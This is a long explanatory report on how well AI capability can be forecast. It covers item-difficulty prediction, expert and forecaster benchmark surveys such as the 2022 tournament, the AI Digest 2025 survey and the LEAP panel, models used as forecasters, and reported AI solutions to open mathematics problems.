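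The method predicts which of two questions is harder, but not how often a model will solve either. McCoy and colleagues chose tasks on which models make mistakes, because a model that gets everything right would show no difference between questions. They mostly used simple prompts, and note that asking a model to work step by step can raise its accuracy substantially. A forecaster shouldn't expect the 51% and 13% to hold for any other model or prompt.

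The derivation also covers only part of how developers train models now. McCoy and colleagues left out every stage after next-word prediction because those stages were much shorter. Reasoning models go through extensive reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers whether or not they are likely text. They also write out intermediate steps, and a model that shifts one letter at a time is less likely to replace the right sentence with a familiar one. Both changes should weaken the effect, but training still starts with next-word prediction.

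Benchmark writers should check whether an item resembles a more familiar one. If a question looks like a well-known puzzle with one detail changed, the puzzle's usual answer is a likely mistake, and the question is probably harder than it seems.

### How people generalise from one answer to the next

Most users have no assessor and predict a model's next answer from the ones they have seen. In *PredictaBoard*, Pacchiardi and colleagues cite an online challenge by the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini, in which people predicted whether GPT-4 would solve particular tasks. The participants did only slightly better than guessing.

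Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people predict whether a model will answer a question correctly. They collected 19,000 examples in which someone saw whether a model had answered one question correctly and then judged how it would do on another. The questions came from 79 tasks in MMLU and BIG-Bench. People generalised in consistent ways, and a program could predict their judgements from the text of the questions.

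Those judgements don't match how language models behave. A person who can solve a hard calculus problem can almost certainly add up an invoice, and people seem to reason about models in the same way. Someone who has seen GPT-4 decode a cipher with a shift of 13 would expect it to manage a shift of 12.

Vafa and colleagues found that a more capable model can do worse than a weaker one on the questions people choose to give it, especially when mistakes have serious consequences. In an invented example, a user has 100 questions and gives each model only those she feels sure it will solve. She has often seen the weaker model fail, so she gives it the ten simplest questions, and it gets all ten right. She has seen the stronger model answer some difficult questions, so she gives it 90, and it gets 78 right. The stronger model is much better overall, but it makes 12 errors she didn't expect, while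 the weaker model makes none.

Unexpected failures are most dangerous in models that are good enough to earn users' trust but still fail on questions that look easy. Reducing the number of failures doesn't remove the danger if the rest are still hard to anticipate, because each correct answer makes users less likely to check the next one.

People may predict a model's successes better by ranking tasks in advance than by generalising from a few impressive answers. The pilot experiment *Numberwang*, run in December 2024, tested language models on a simple form of scientific research. Each model received three lists of numbers that followed a hidden rule, proposed further lists to test its ideas, and then stated the rule. The rules ranged from "the numbers must increase" to "each number is the first non-zero digit of the previous one divided by 17".

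Before the test, the researchers ranked ten rules by expected difficulty, and the results mostly matched their ranking. The main exception was a variation on the hailstone sequence, a famous problem that involves halving even numbers and applying a different rule to odd ones. Models found this rule more often than expected, possibly because their training data contain many descriptions of the original. McCoy and colleagues had predicted this task-frequency effect, and a forecaster who had adjusted for it might have ranked the rule as easier.

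The evidence is weak, though. The 11 models found only 12 rules in 110 attempts, and seven of those successes came from two models, so a few lucky answers could have changed the order. In about a quarter of the attempts, mainly by smaller models, the reply wasn't in the required format. Such failures depend on the harness, not on how hard a rule is to discover.

### Whether internals improve the forecast

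All the methods so far work from outside the model. Information from its internals, such as whether it has stored the fact a question asks for, might better predict whether it will answer correctly. One method calculates a confidence score from the probabilities the model gives to the tokens of its answer. Another trains a probe, a small program that reads the model's activations and predicts whether the answer will be correct. Users can also ask the model how confident it is, which needs no access to internals but relies on the model's ability to judge its own accuracy.

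A model's raw confidence can be badly wrong. *On the Evaluation of Capability Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Hu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama 3 8B on ten datasets. The model's average confidence on a dataset differed from its actual score by an average of 29 percentage points, mostly because it was overconfident. A standard correction for overconfidence didn't solve the problem.

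A simple forecast, that the model would score as well as it had on earlier questions from the same dataset, had a smaller error than average confidence on all ten. It needs only the model's past answers and an answer key, while the confidence scores require token probabilities.

Badly calibrated confidence can still help predict which single questions a model will get right. A model that is 99% confident in its right answers and 90% confident in its wrong ones is badly calibrated, but its confidence separates the two perfectly. Hu and colleagues got their best results from methods that use questions with known answers to learn how uncertainty in the token probabilities relates to accuracy. A forecaster has to work out this relationship for each model instead of treating the probabilities as the chance that an answer is right.

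Earlier studies reviewed in *PredictaBoard*, by Pacchiardi and colleagues, had mixed results in predicting success on single questions. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues trained language models to predict whether they could answer a question. The models predicted this reasonably well on familiar tasks but struggled on new ones, as outside assessors also do. In 2024, Schellaert and colleagues found that an outside assessor predicted results on more than 100 BIG-Bench tasks better than the models' own confidence did. Pawitan and Holmes found the same year that different measures of a model's confidence often disagreed and only partly reflected whether its answers were correct.

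A model's confidence in a finished answer also has an unfair advantage over an assessor that reads only the question and forecasts before the model answers, because the confidence can draw on the answer itself. If the confidence is more accurate, the gain may come from the extra working rather than from access to the model's internals.

A probe that reads the activations before the model starts its answer avoids this problem. PredictaBoard's rules allow such probes, so it could be used to compare them with text-based predictors on the same questions. However, all 492 pairs in its first release use only the text of the question, so its results don't show whether a probe would do better. On the MMLU-Pro test questions, a probe would have to beat an AUC of about 0.7.

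A probe that beat the assessors in PredictaBoard wouldn't show that internals are necessary, because those assessors rely on embeddings, and Zhou and colleagues' results suggest that demand ratings are a much better outside method on unfamiliar questions. If a probe reached 0.8 on MMLU-Pro and demand ratings reached 0.79, access to the activations would have added almost nothing. A fair test would compare both methods on the same questions and the same model, then repeat the comparison on a benchmark that wasn't used to train either method.

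## Forecasts of benchmark scores by experts and forecasters

The methods described so far follow fixed procedures. People who forecast by judgement can also use information that no formula includes, such as how hard companies are competing on a benchmark. Since 2022, several groups have collected such forecasts before anyone knew the results, so their accuracy can be checked.

### Collecting a forecast

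In *AI 2025 Forecasts*, a survey run by the website AI Digest, Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) asked for predictions of the best score on Cybench by 31 December 2025. They also wrote a resolution rule, which states which results count, so that people could later agree whether a forecast was right. The rule covered only the 40 tasks published in August 2024, so later changes to the benchmark wouldn't matter.

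The rule also has to cover the number of attempts. When OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 in December 2024, it reported 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified. Binksmith and colleagues didn't count this result because, by their account, it was the best of five attempts, and engineers can't normally use the hidden tests to choose the attempt that passes. The best result they counted that month was 62%.

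The simplest questions ask whether a score will pass a threshold. In Metaculus' *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2026?*, 293 people gave the probability that a model would score above 85% on a set of very hard mathematics problems, and no model did. Someone who expected a score of 40% and someone who expected 70% could both have answered "5%", so the answers are weak evidence of what score people expected.

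Asking for quantiles avoids this problem. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) asks forecasters for a 25th, a 50th and a 75th percentile. A forecaster who answers 30%, 40% and 55% thinks the score is equally likely to be above or below 40%, and gives it a one-in-four chance of being below 30%.

The organisers then usually take the median of everyone's 50th percentiles. If five people answer 20%, 35%, 40%, 45% and 95%, the median is 40%, but the 95% answer pulls the mean up to 47%. The median doesn't show how much people disagree, so reading it alone can make the experts seem more certain than they are. Murphy and colleagues found that disagreement between experts made up 51% of the total variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty made up the other 49%.

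### The 2022 tournament

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 169 people took part in the tournament between June and October 2022. Some were experts in fields such as AI, climate and nuclear weapons, and others were superforecasters, who had excellent records in earlier forecasting competitions, mostly on geopolitics.

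By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. Three were about the benchmarks MATH (problems from mathematics competitions), MMLU, and QuALITY (questions about long texts). A fourth was about when an AI system would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025. The table shows the probabilities the two groups had given to the actual outcomes, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

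| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

For the three benchmarks, the figures are presumably the probabilities assigned to a score at least as high as the real one. Over many questions, well-calibrated forecasters would assign such outcomes an average probability near 50%. Both groups were far below that. However, the four results are not independent evidence, because faster progress in AI generally would have raised all of them.

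The forecasters were too optimistic about some other technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper in 2024 than it was, and they overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air. Their errors on AI therefore need an explanation specific to AI rather than general pessimism about technology.

The Forecasting Research Institute also reports that individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, "no change" and "the trend continues", on the full set of 38 questions. Many of those questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, where both rules do well. AI benchmark scores rose much faster than people expected, so the result doesn't show that "no change" was a good forecast for them.

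The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts. There was weak evidence that the median beat a forecast of "no change", but no evidence that it beat the trend.

### The AI Digest survey for 2025

The AI Digest survey ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, and 421 people answered at least some of its questions. Epoch AI later compared their median forecasts with the results. The second column shows the best scores at the time, including figures the organisers added after OpenAI announced o3.

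| Benchmark | Best score at the time | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (research engineering) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing bugs) | 55%, then 71.7% with o3 | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 2%, then 24% with o3 | 40% | 40.7% |

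On the four benchmarks scored in percentages, the mean absolute error was 10 points. A "no change" forecast would have been off by 30 points on average, even starting from the o3 figures. The respondents did much better than the 2022 tournament's participants, but they were forecasting only one year ahead.

Most of the respondents found the survey through AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X, and they weren't typical of AI researchers. According to Epoch AI, 73% reported some professional or academic experience in AI, and four-fifths of those had five years or less. Half of the respondents expected machines that outperform people at every task by 2030, and three-quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction.

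Respondents who expected such machines by 2030 did no better than those who expected them later, although people who always predict fast progress might be expected to do well in any year when it happens. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports a similar result for the project's own staff, who expect especially fast progress. They forecast Cybench scores well, but their worst forecasts were too high, on SWE-bench Verified for one of them and on RE-Bench for two others.

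### The same errors in log-odds

The next table converts the scores to log-odds so that errors can be compared across benchmarks. It uses the o3 figures as starting points where available, and leaves out RE-Bench because its score isn't a success rate and can exceed 1.

| Benchmark | Start | Expected step | Measured step | Error of the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 1.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 too high |
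| Cybench | 35% | 1.1 | 2.1 | 1.0 too low |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 1.5 | 2.1 | 0.6 too low |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 0.7 | 0.8 | less than 0.1 too low |

The forecasters expected about the same progress on SWE-bench Verified as on Cybench, but Cybench scores advanced four times as far. The errors on SWE-bench Verified and OSWorld were nearly equal in log-odds, although one was 7 percentage points and the other almost 13.

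Two of the starting points are doubtful. If o3's best-of-five result doesn't count, SWE-bench Verified started at 62%, which makes the expected step 1.5 and the measured step 1.0. The US AI Safety Institute had already measured 45% on Cybench for OpenAI's o1 when Binksmith and colleagues, unaware of this, told respondents that the best score was 35%. With the correct starting point of 45%, the expected step was 0.7 and the measured step 1.7. Neither change affects the errors in the last column, which depend only on the forecast and the result.

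### Why Cybench came out too low and SWE-bench too high

The outdated starting point may explain almost half of the Cybench error. If respondents had started from the correct figure of 45% and expected the same increase of 1.1 in log-odds, they would have forecast about 71%. That is 9 percentage points above their actual forecast and 11 below the result.

A few dozen respondents also explained their reasoning. Epoch AI concludes from these notes that some didn't extrapolate the existing trend and mainly argued that the tasks were hard. Others thought companies would avoid reporting high scores on a cybersecurity benchmark because they might attract unwanted attention from regulators and the public. Companies were less reluctant to report them than these respondents had assumed.

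Respondents argued that reasoning models were well suited to programming and that companies were training specifically for SWE-bench Verified. Some added that scores tend to rise quickly once they reach the steep part of the S-curve. Epoch AI thinks these arguments are broadly right and is puzzled that the score didn't get closer to 90%.

The S-curve may level off below 100%. Together, the models that Epoch AI had run on the benchmark had solved 87% of its problems. If 87% were the practical maximum, the rise from 71.7% to 80.9% would be a step of about 1.0 on a curve that ends there, almost exactly what respondents expected. They would then have judged the models' progress correctly, but their forecast of 88% would have been impossible. This is only a rough check, since a later model might solve some of the remaining 13%.

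Other forecasts for SWE-bench Verified were also too high. The scenario *AI 2027* predicted a best score of 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best was 74.5%, according to AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. Pimpale and colleagues fitted curves to earlier models, and the resulting forecasts, like the survey's, were too high on SWE-bench Verified and too low on Cybench. Fitting curves doesn't involve guessing what companies will choose to report, so at least part of the survey's error probably came from the available data.

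### How much of the accuracy was luck

The FrontierMath forecast was off by less than a point, but it combined two groups whose median forecasts were much less accurate. Epoch AI notes that the median forecast made before the o3 announcement was about 30 points too low, while the median made after it was about 10 points too high. The early respondents hadn't seen the score jump from 2% to 24%, and the later ones expected too much further improvement. If the survey had opened three weeks later, after the announcement, its forecast would probably have been less accurate.

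The starting point was also inflated. OpenAI measured o3's 24% itself, but the final result came from Epoch AI, whose own best figure for o3 was 18.7%. Starting from 18.7%, the measured step was 1.1 rather than 0.8.

The close match on RE-Bench is uncertain for a different reason. The question covered all seven of the benchmark's tasks, but the result of 1.13 comes from Gemini 3 Pro on only five. Other leading models might have scored higher if someone had tested them. Some respondents also forecast average scores above 1.82, the maximum possible under the per-task limits estimated in the survey's own background material.

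OSWorld's maintainers revised most of its tasks in July 2025, and about a tenth of the tasks depend on live web pages, which can change. Respondents disagreed about what made the tasks hard. Those with low forecasts thought models would struggle to interpret images of the screen, but Epoch AI points out that a model can do much of OSWorld without using the graphical interface.

Respondents could also give an 80% interval for each forecast, and about 130 to 150 of them did so for each benchmark. The share of intervals that contained the result ranged from 70% on Cybench to 87% on SWE-bench Verified. The average was 81%, close to the ideal of 80%, though this is based on only five benchmarks. On Cybench, the median forecast was 62% and the actual score was 82%, but 70% of these respondents had included 82% in their intervals, which made the intervals a useful warning that the score could be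 well above the median forecast.

AI Digest and the AI Futures Project have repeated the exercise for 2026. Respondents had until 25 January 2026 to forecast end-of-year benchmark scores.

### The LEAP panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has collected forecasts every month since June 2025. It began with 339 experts, including computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and employees of AI companies. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. The experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys.

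| Question | Median forecasts | Best result so far |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath by 2030 | experts 75%, public 50% | 94% (September 2026) |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard problems, 2026 | experts 14% | at least 33% |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard problems, end of 2030 | experts 33% | at least 33% |
| Longest 80% time horizon by end of 2026 | experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5, public 3 | 3.1 hours (May 2026) |

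The FrontierMath result comes from *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), an essay by a member of the panel. In the panel's first surveys, only 23% of the experts gave a median forecast of 90% or more for 2030. By Todd's figure, models took about a year to pass the scores that more than three-quarters of the experts had expected in five years. The comparison is inexact because the benchmark's maintainers have since corrected errors in its problems.

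In November and December 2025, the panel forecast scores on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult competitive programming. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon afterwards, the level the median expert had expected at the end of 2030. Todd gives a much higher figure, 53% by the end of 2025.

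The two figures may refer to different sets of problems. LiveCodeBench Pro adds new problems every quarter, and GPT-5.2's 33% is for the third quarter of 2025. A reader commented under the institute's post that this set has 15 hard problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. Eight out of 15 would be 53%, so Todd's figure could come from a better result on the same set, but he doesn't name the set.

With only 15 problems, each one counts for almost 7 percentage points, and the forecast of 14% corresponds to about two correct answers. A score of five out of 15 has a standard error of about 12 points, so a gap of 20 points between two results could easily be due to chance.

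According to the same comment, the four leading models before GPT-5.2 had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. GPT-5.2 therefore solved four more problems than any one of them, but only two more than the four together. The median forecast for 2026 was still too low by either comparison, though how much too low depends on which quarterly set of problems a later model takes.

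METR's 80% time horizon is the length of software task that a model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. When the panel answered in April and May 2026, the organisers listed the longest horizon so far as 1.5 hours. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. That result was already above the public's forecast for the end of the year and close to the other two groups' forecasts.

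The experts' forecast of 3.4 hours implies that the time horizon doubles about every seven months, starting from 1.5 hours in April. If they had started from Mythos Preview's result and applied the same rate, they would have forecast over 6 hours. As on Cybench, the starting point was out of date before respondents finished answering.

The panel's questions give no clear evidence that superforecasters do worse than experts. The two groups' median forecasts for the time horizon were almost the same, and the Forecasting Research Institute finds that they usually agree. When they differ, experts tend to expect more progress. Superforecasters also disagree widely with one another. A quarter of them expected a score of at least 60% on LiveCodeBench Pro's hard problems by 2030, far above the experts' median.

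### Todd's review of his own forecasts

Todd's essay is a secondary source, but he compares several groups and includes his own mistakes. In August 2025, he forecast that models would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but they reached about 40% a year before that deadline. His forecast of 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro by the same date was also too low, though higher than most panel members' forecasts. He also forecast an 80% time horizon of 6 hours by the end of 2026, which he considers on track.

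Todd gives two main reasons for his errors. In early 2025, he didn't know whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also judged progress in percentage points instead of on a logarithmic scale, so gains at low scores looked smaller than they were.

He says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts improved. The time-horizon forecast fits this claim, but it doesn't resolve until December 2026. His LiveCodeBench Pro forecast fits it less well, because the panel answered that question in late 2025.

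He concludes more broadly that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress most, experts did somewhat better, and leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. The AI Digest survey is an exception to the general underestimation, since its median forecast was too high on SWE-bench Verified and nearly right on FrontierMath.

Judging forecasts before their deadline also makes underestimates easier to find than overestimates. The best score on a benchmark can't fall, so a forecast is clearly too low once that score passes it, whereas nobody can be sure that a forecast for December 2026 is too high until that month. A review written in October will therefore contain too many underestimates, unless it covers only questions whose deadlines have passed. The 2022 tournament and the 2025 survey don't have this problem.

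### Explaining the errors

The LiveCodeBench Pro forecasts seem to have been extrapolated on the wrong scale, in percentages rather than log-odds. The leading models solved about 7% of the hard problems before GPT-5.2, and the median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% at the end of 2030. That is a gain of 7 percentage points in the first year and about 5 a year after that, which is close to a straight line. In log-odds, it is a gain of 0.8 in the first year and then less than 0.3 a year. Even on SWE-bench Verified, the slowest benchmark to improve in the AI Digest survey, scores rose by 0.5 in 2025.

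The respondents expected too small an increase in Cybench scores, whichever scale they used. The scores started between 35% and 45%, where percentages and log-odds rise almost in proportion, so the choice of scale can't explain the error.

Some of the remaining errors, including Todd's, could come from doubting a recent trend. But forecasters also make the opposite mistake. The respondents who saw o3's FrontierMath result raised their forecasts too far, and Epoch AI's analyst also forecast too high when he wrote in May 2025 that he expected a score well above 50% by the end of the year. Forecasters had to guess whether one surprising result was a single jump or the start of a faster trend.

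People may also judge a task by how hard it is for humans. Some respondents did this for Cybench, whose hardest task took the fastest professional team almost 25 hours. The same reasoning can make forecasts too high. FrontierMath's problems range from undergraduate to research level, so Epoch AI's analyst reasoned that a model that could solve most graduate-level problems might score about 75%. The result was 40.7%, because models don't master one level before the next.

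An outdated starting point is the easiest of these causes to fix. Before using a panel's median, a forecaster can look for results the panel didn't have. She can then add the gain the panel expected, in log-odds, to the current best score, and compare that gain with how much models improved on similar benchmarks over the past year. For LiveCodeBench Pro, this comparison would have shown, before GPT-5.2 came out, that the forecast for 2030 was too low.

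### Asking AI systems for the forecast

A language model can answer the same questions as a panel at much lower cost. In the EVALCAST study, GPT-5 predicted published scores better than a few PhD students did, but all the scores were for existing models. Forecasting the best score a year ahead also requires judging how fast models will improve, and the evidence on that comes mostly from related tasks.

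The most similar task is predicting how a change to a machine-learning system will affect its score. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, had models propose 288 changes to programs for eight past data-science competitions, then ran the changed programs. One change, adding a second model and averaging the two models' predictions, reduced a program's error from 0.432 to 0.361. Five leading models then predicted each new score from the task, the current program and its score, and the proposed change.

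Claude Opus 5.5 made the best predictions. It correctly predicted whether the score would improve or get worse in 82% of cases, and its predictions explained 49% of the variance in the results. GPT-6 Astra's predictions explained 38% of the variance, and those of the weakest model, Kimi K3, explained 13%. Accuracy varied a lot between tasks. Opus 5.5's predictions explained 94% of the variance for detecting toxic comments but only 39% for identifying dog breeds from photographs.

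Bansal and colleagues also conclude that every model underestimates large changes. When the actual change was 2 standard deviations, Opus 5.5 predicted about 1.2 on average. But any forecaster with incomplete information will seem to underestimate the changes that turn out largest, because their size comes partly from things nobody could have known in advance.

A fairer check starts from the predictions and compares them with the actual changes. The published figures imply that when Opus 5.5 predicted a change of 1 standard deviation, the actual change averaged about 0.8 standard deviations. Its predictions were therefore slightly too large, and someone using them to choose experiments should reduce them a little.

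A similar problem affects *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, in which Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) asked six models about 4,760 scientific advances published between January 2024 and March 2026. The models dated the advances too late, GPT-5.4 by 9.5 months on average. However, the questions covered only advances that had appeared by March 2026, so a forecaster who reasonably allowed for later dates would still seem to predict dates that were too late.

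The yes-or-no questions are better evidence because they mixed real advances with altered versions that hadn't happened. GPT-5.4 got 49% of them right, less than the 57% it would have scored by answering "no" every time. So a model that can judge a proposed experiment may still be unable to predict which results a whole field will produce.

On general questions about future events, models come closer to the best human forecasters. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports a Brier score of 0.101 for GPT-4.5 and 0.081 for superforecasters. The institute has since claimed that several models are statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that the human scores date from a single exercise in 2024, while the models keep improving. Good Judgment's business depends on superforecasters,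 but the objection is reasonable, because it is hard to compare people and models that answer different questions in different years.

The 2026 survey allows a more direct test. Anyone can give its questions to a model that has no web access and whose training data end before the survey closed, then compare the model's answers with the human median once the results are known.

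## Forecast dates for named tasks: what came early and what came late

Forecasters can predict when a machine will first be able to do a named task, such as proving a famous theorem, instead of predicting a benchmark score. These forecasts don't need a benchmark, so they can cover work that is hard to turn into test items. But someone later has to judge whether a machine has done the task, and the answer can depend on exactly how the task was worded.

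### The AI Impacts surveys

The research group AI Impacts surveyed published AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the answers of 2,778 researchers to the 2023 survey, which covered 39 tasks among other topics. Some tasks were physical, such as folding laundry. A language model could at least attempt many of the others, such as building a website that takes payments, writing a bestselling novel or repeating a published machine-learning study.

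A task counted as feasible once one of the best-resourced labs could get a machine to do it in less than a year, if the lab chose to. A task can therefore become feasible up to a year before anyone demonstrates it.

Each researcher answered questions about four tasks, which gave about 250 answers per task. For each one, they gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's three points, averaged the curves, and reported the year in which the average probability reached 50%. If one researcher gives a 90% chance by 2035 and another gives 10%, the reported date is 2035, although neither would have named that year as their own 50% date. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, notes that both the fitting and the averaging involve judgement.

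The answers depend heavily on how the question is asked. Half the researchers were given fixed probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and named a year for each. The other half were given fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years, and named a probability for each. For the question of how soon machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, the first group's answers led to a date 17 years away and the second group's led to a date 34 years away. Grace and colleagues don't know which version is more accurate, so they gave both equal weight.

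Asking about occupations instead of tasks made an even bigger difference. The table shows the years in which the combined forecasts reached 50%. The 2024 figures come from Portfolio.hu's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the latest survey.

| Survey | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | Machines can take over every occupation |
|---|---|---|
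| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

The two dates are more than 50 years apart in every survey, although they should be close together because an occupation is roughly a collection of tasks. Grace and colleagues suggest that people who read the word "occupation" may think of physical work, or of employers actually replacing their staff. Respondents also answered questions about particular jobs, such as surgeon, just before the question about all occupations, which may have made them more cautious.

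The dates for single tasks don't fit the overall dates well either. Between 2022 and 2023, the date for "every task" moved 13 years earlier, but the dates for the 32 tasks in both surveys moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of them moved later. In the 2024 survey, the date for solving a famous open problem in mathematics was about 2054, according to Todd, which is 12 years after the forecast date for machines doing every task better than people, including mathematics. Answers this inconsistent seem to reflect a general sense of "soon" or "far off" more than a calculation.

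AI Impacts collected the latest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. Of the researchers it invited, 10% replied, and it included 1,580 of those who replied in its analysis. Portfolio.hu reports that staff of the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts sampled from.

### Tasks, forecasts and outcomes

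The 2023 respondents forecast dates from 2035 to 2050 for the six tasks they expected to take longest. None of these tasks can be late yet, so any tasks that came late must be among those with earlier forecast dates.

The blog Planned Obsolescence (2026) published ten such forecasts in January 2026 and scored them in mid-August. Its writer chose five tasks that she thought had about an 80% chance of being done by the end of the year, and five harder ones that she put at about 20%. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), on the website AI Forecast Ledger, grades well-known public predictions. The table combines tasks from the surveys and these two sources.

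| Task | Forecast | Outcome | Who judged it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics without further human input | 2050 (2023 survey), about 2054 (2024 survey) | probably September 2026 | proof-checking software and outside mathematicians; no prize awarded |
| Routinely find and prove theorems fit for top journals | 2045 (2023 survey) | disputed | no agreed judgement |
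| Play a game like Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | 80% by end of 2026 | May or June 2026 | Planned Obsolescence |
| Organise a birthday party for about 20 guests | 80% by end of 2026 | unclear in August 2026 | Planned Obsolescence |
| Organise a wedding for 100 guests | 20% by end of 2026 | not done by August 2026 | Planned Obsolescence |
| Write 90% of code | 2025 | missed | AI Forecast Ledger |
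| Join the workforce as AI agents | 2025 | missed | AI Forecast Ledger |
| Be smarter than any human | end of 2025 | missed | AI Forecast Ledger |

### The unsolved mathematics problem

The survey item describes a machine that receives a list of long-standing unsolved problems and solves one "without more input from humans". Its main example is the seven Millennium Prize problems. The Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million for each of them since 2000.

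On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved one of the Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that the equations describing fluid motion can break down because a smooth flow can develop a singularity in a finite time. Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026) reports that about 10,000 agents worked on the problem for 88 hours, at an estimated cost of at least $10 million. The agents' combined working time was about 100 years.

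OpenAI released the proof as a paper and as code in Lean, a language in which software can check every logical step. The check is very reliable, but it shows only that the code proves the statement at the top of the file. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* explains that a person still has to confirm that this statement matches the original problem.

In October, a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that OpenAI's Lean code doesn't match its paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen still thinks the code contains a correct solution, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. The code is therefore stronger evidence than the argument in the paper.

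In early December, no one had claimed the prize yet, and OpenAI had said it wouldn't try to. Todd thinks formal validation could take several years.

It is harder to tell whether the machine worked without human input. Several mathematicians coordinated the agents, though Daily Baltic reports that they didn't contribute as subject experts. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who had been working on related equations with Anthropic's Levent Alpöge, accused OpenAI of copying their unusual approach. OpenAI denied having had access to their work, according to The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field*. If the agents started from a human idea, the result would show less about what they can do alone.

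A second famous result fits the wording less well because it was a collaboration. On 20 November, Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about how prime numbers are distributed. There is strong evidence that the proof is correct: independent mathematicians ran several proof-checkers on the 17 million lines of Lean code and found every step valid, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. Alpöge chose the approach himself, but Claude supplied key steps that he doesn't yet fully understand.

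But the survey item doesn't require a Millennium problem. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reports that in May 2026 OpenAI published a counterexample to the unit distance conjecture, a geometry problem open since 1946. By October, OpenAI claimed to have solved hundreds of open problems. Unless nearly all of these results turn out to be wrong or to depend on human ideas, a machine has done the task about 28 years before the date in the 2024 survey. Even if mathematicians didn't accept this until 2030, the forecast would still be more than 20 years too late.

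Other forecasters expected the result earlier than the survey's respondents did, but few expected it this soon. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) describes an expert panel that considered an easier goal, AI giving substantial help with a Millennium problem by 2040. The most optimistic quarter of the experts gave this an 81% chance and the most pessimistic quarter 30%. Todd gave a 7% chance of a solution by the end of 2027. He had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas.

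Mathematics also suits a method that these forecasters may have underrated. A developer can run thousands of agents and discard every attempted proof that fails the Lean check. The model doesn't have to be reliable, because only one attempt has to pass.

The related item on theorems for top journals is harder to judge, because the AI must also choose the theorems and do the work "routinely and autonomously". Planned Obsolescence gave a 20% chance that an AI would write a publishable mathematics or computer science paper from scratch in 2026. Its writer thought at first that this had clearly happened, but several people objected that agents couldn't explain their results well enough to write the paper. The survey's respondents had expected AI to produce publishable theorems five years before it solved a famous open problem. AI may have solved the famous problem first, because finding a proof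 and writing a good paper are different abilities.

### Claims that a task was out of reach

Some people have claimed that a kind of system could never do a task. In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller asked GPT-2 to complete "Three plus five equals". GPT-2 failed, and they wrote that the problem was beyond its current capability and, they would argue, beyond that of any language model trained only on text.

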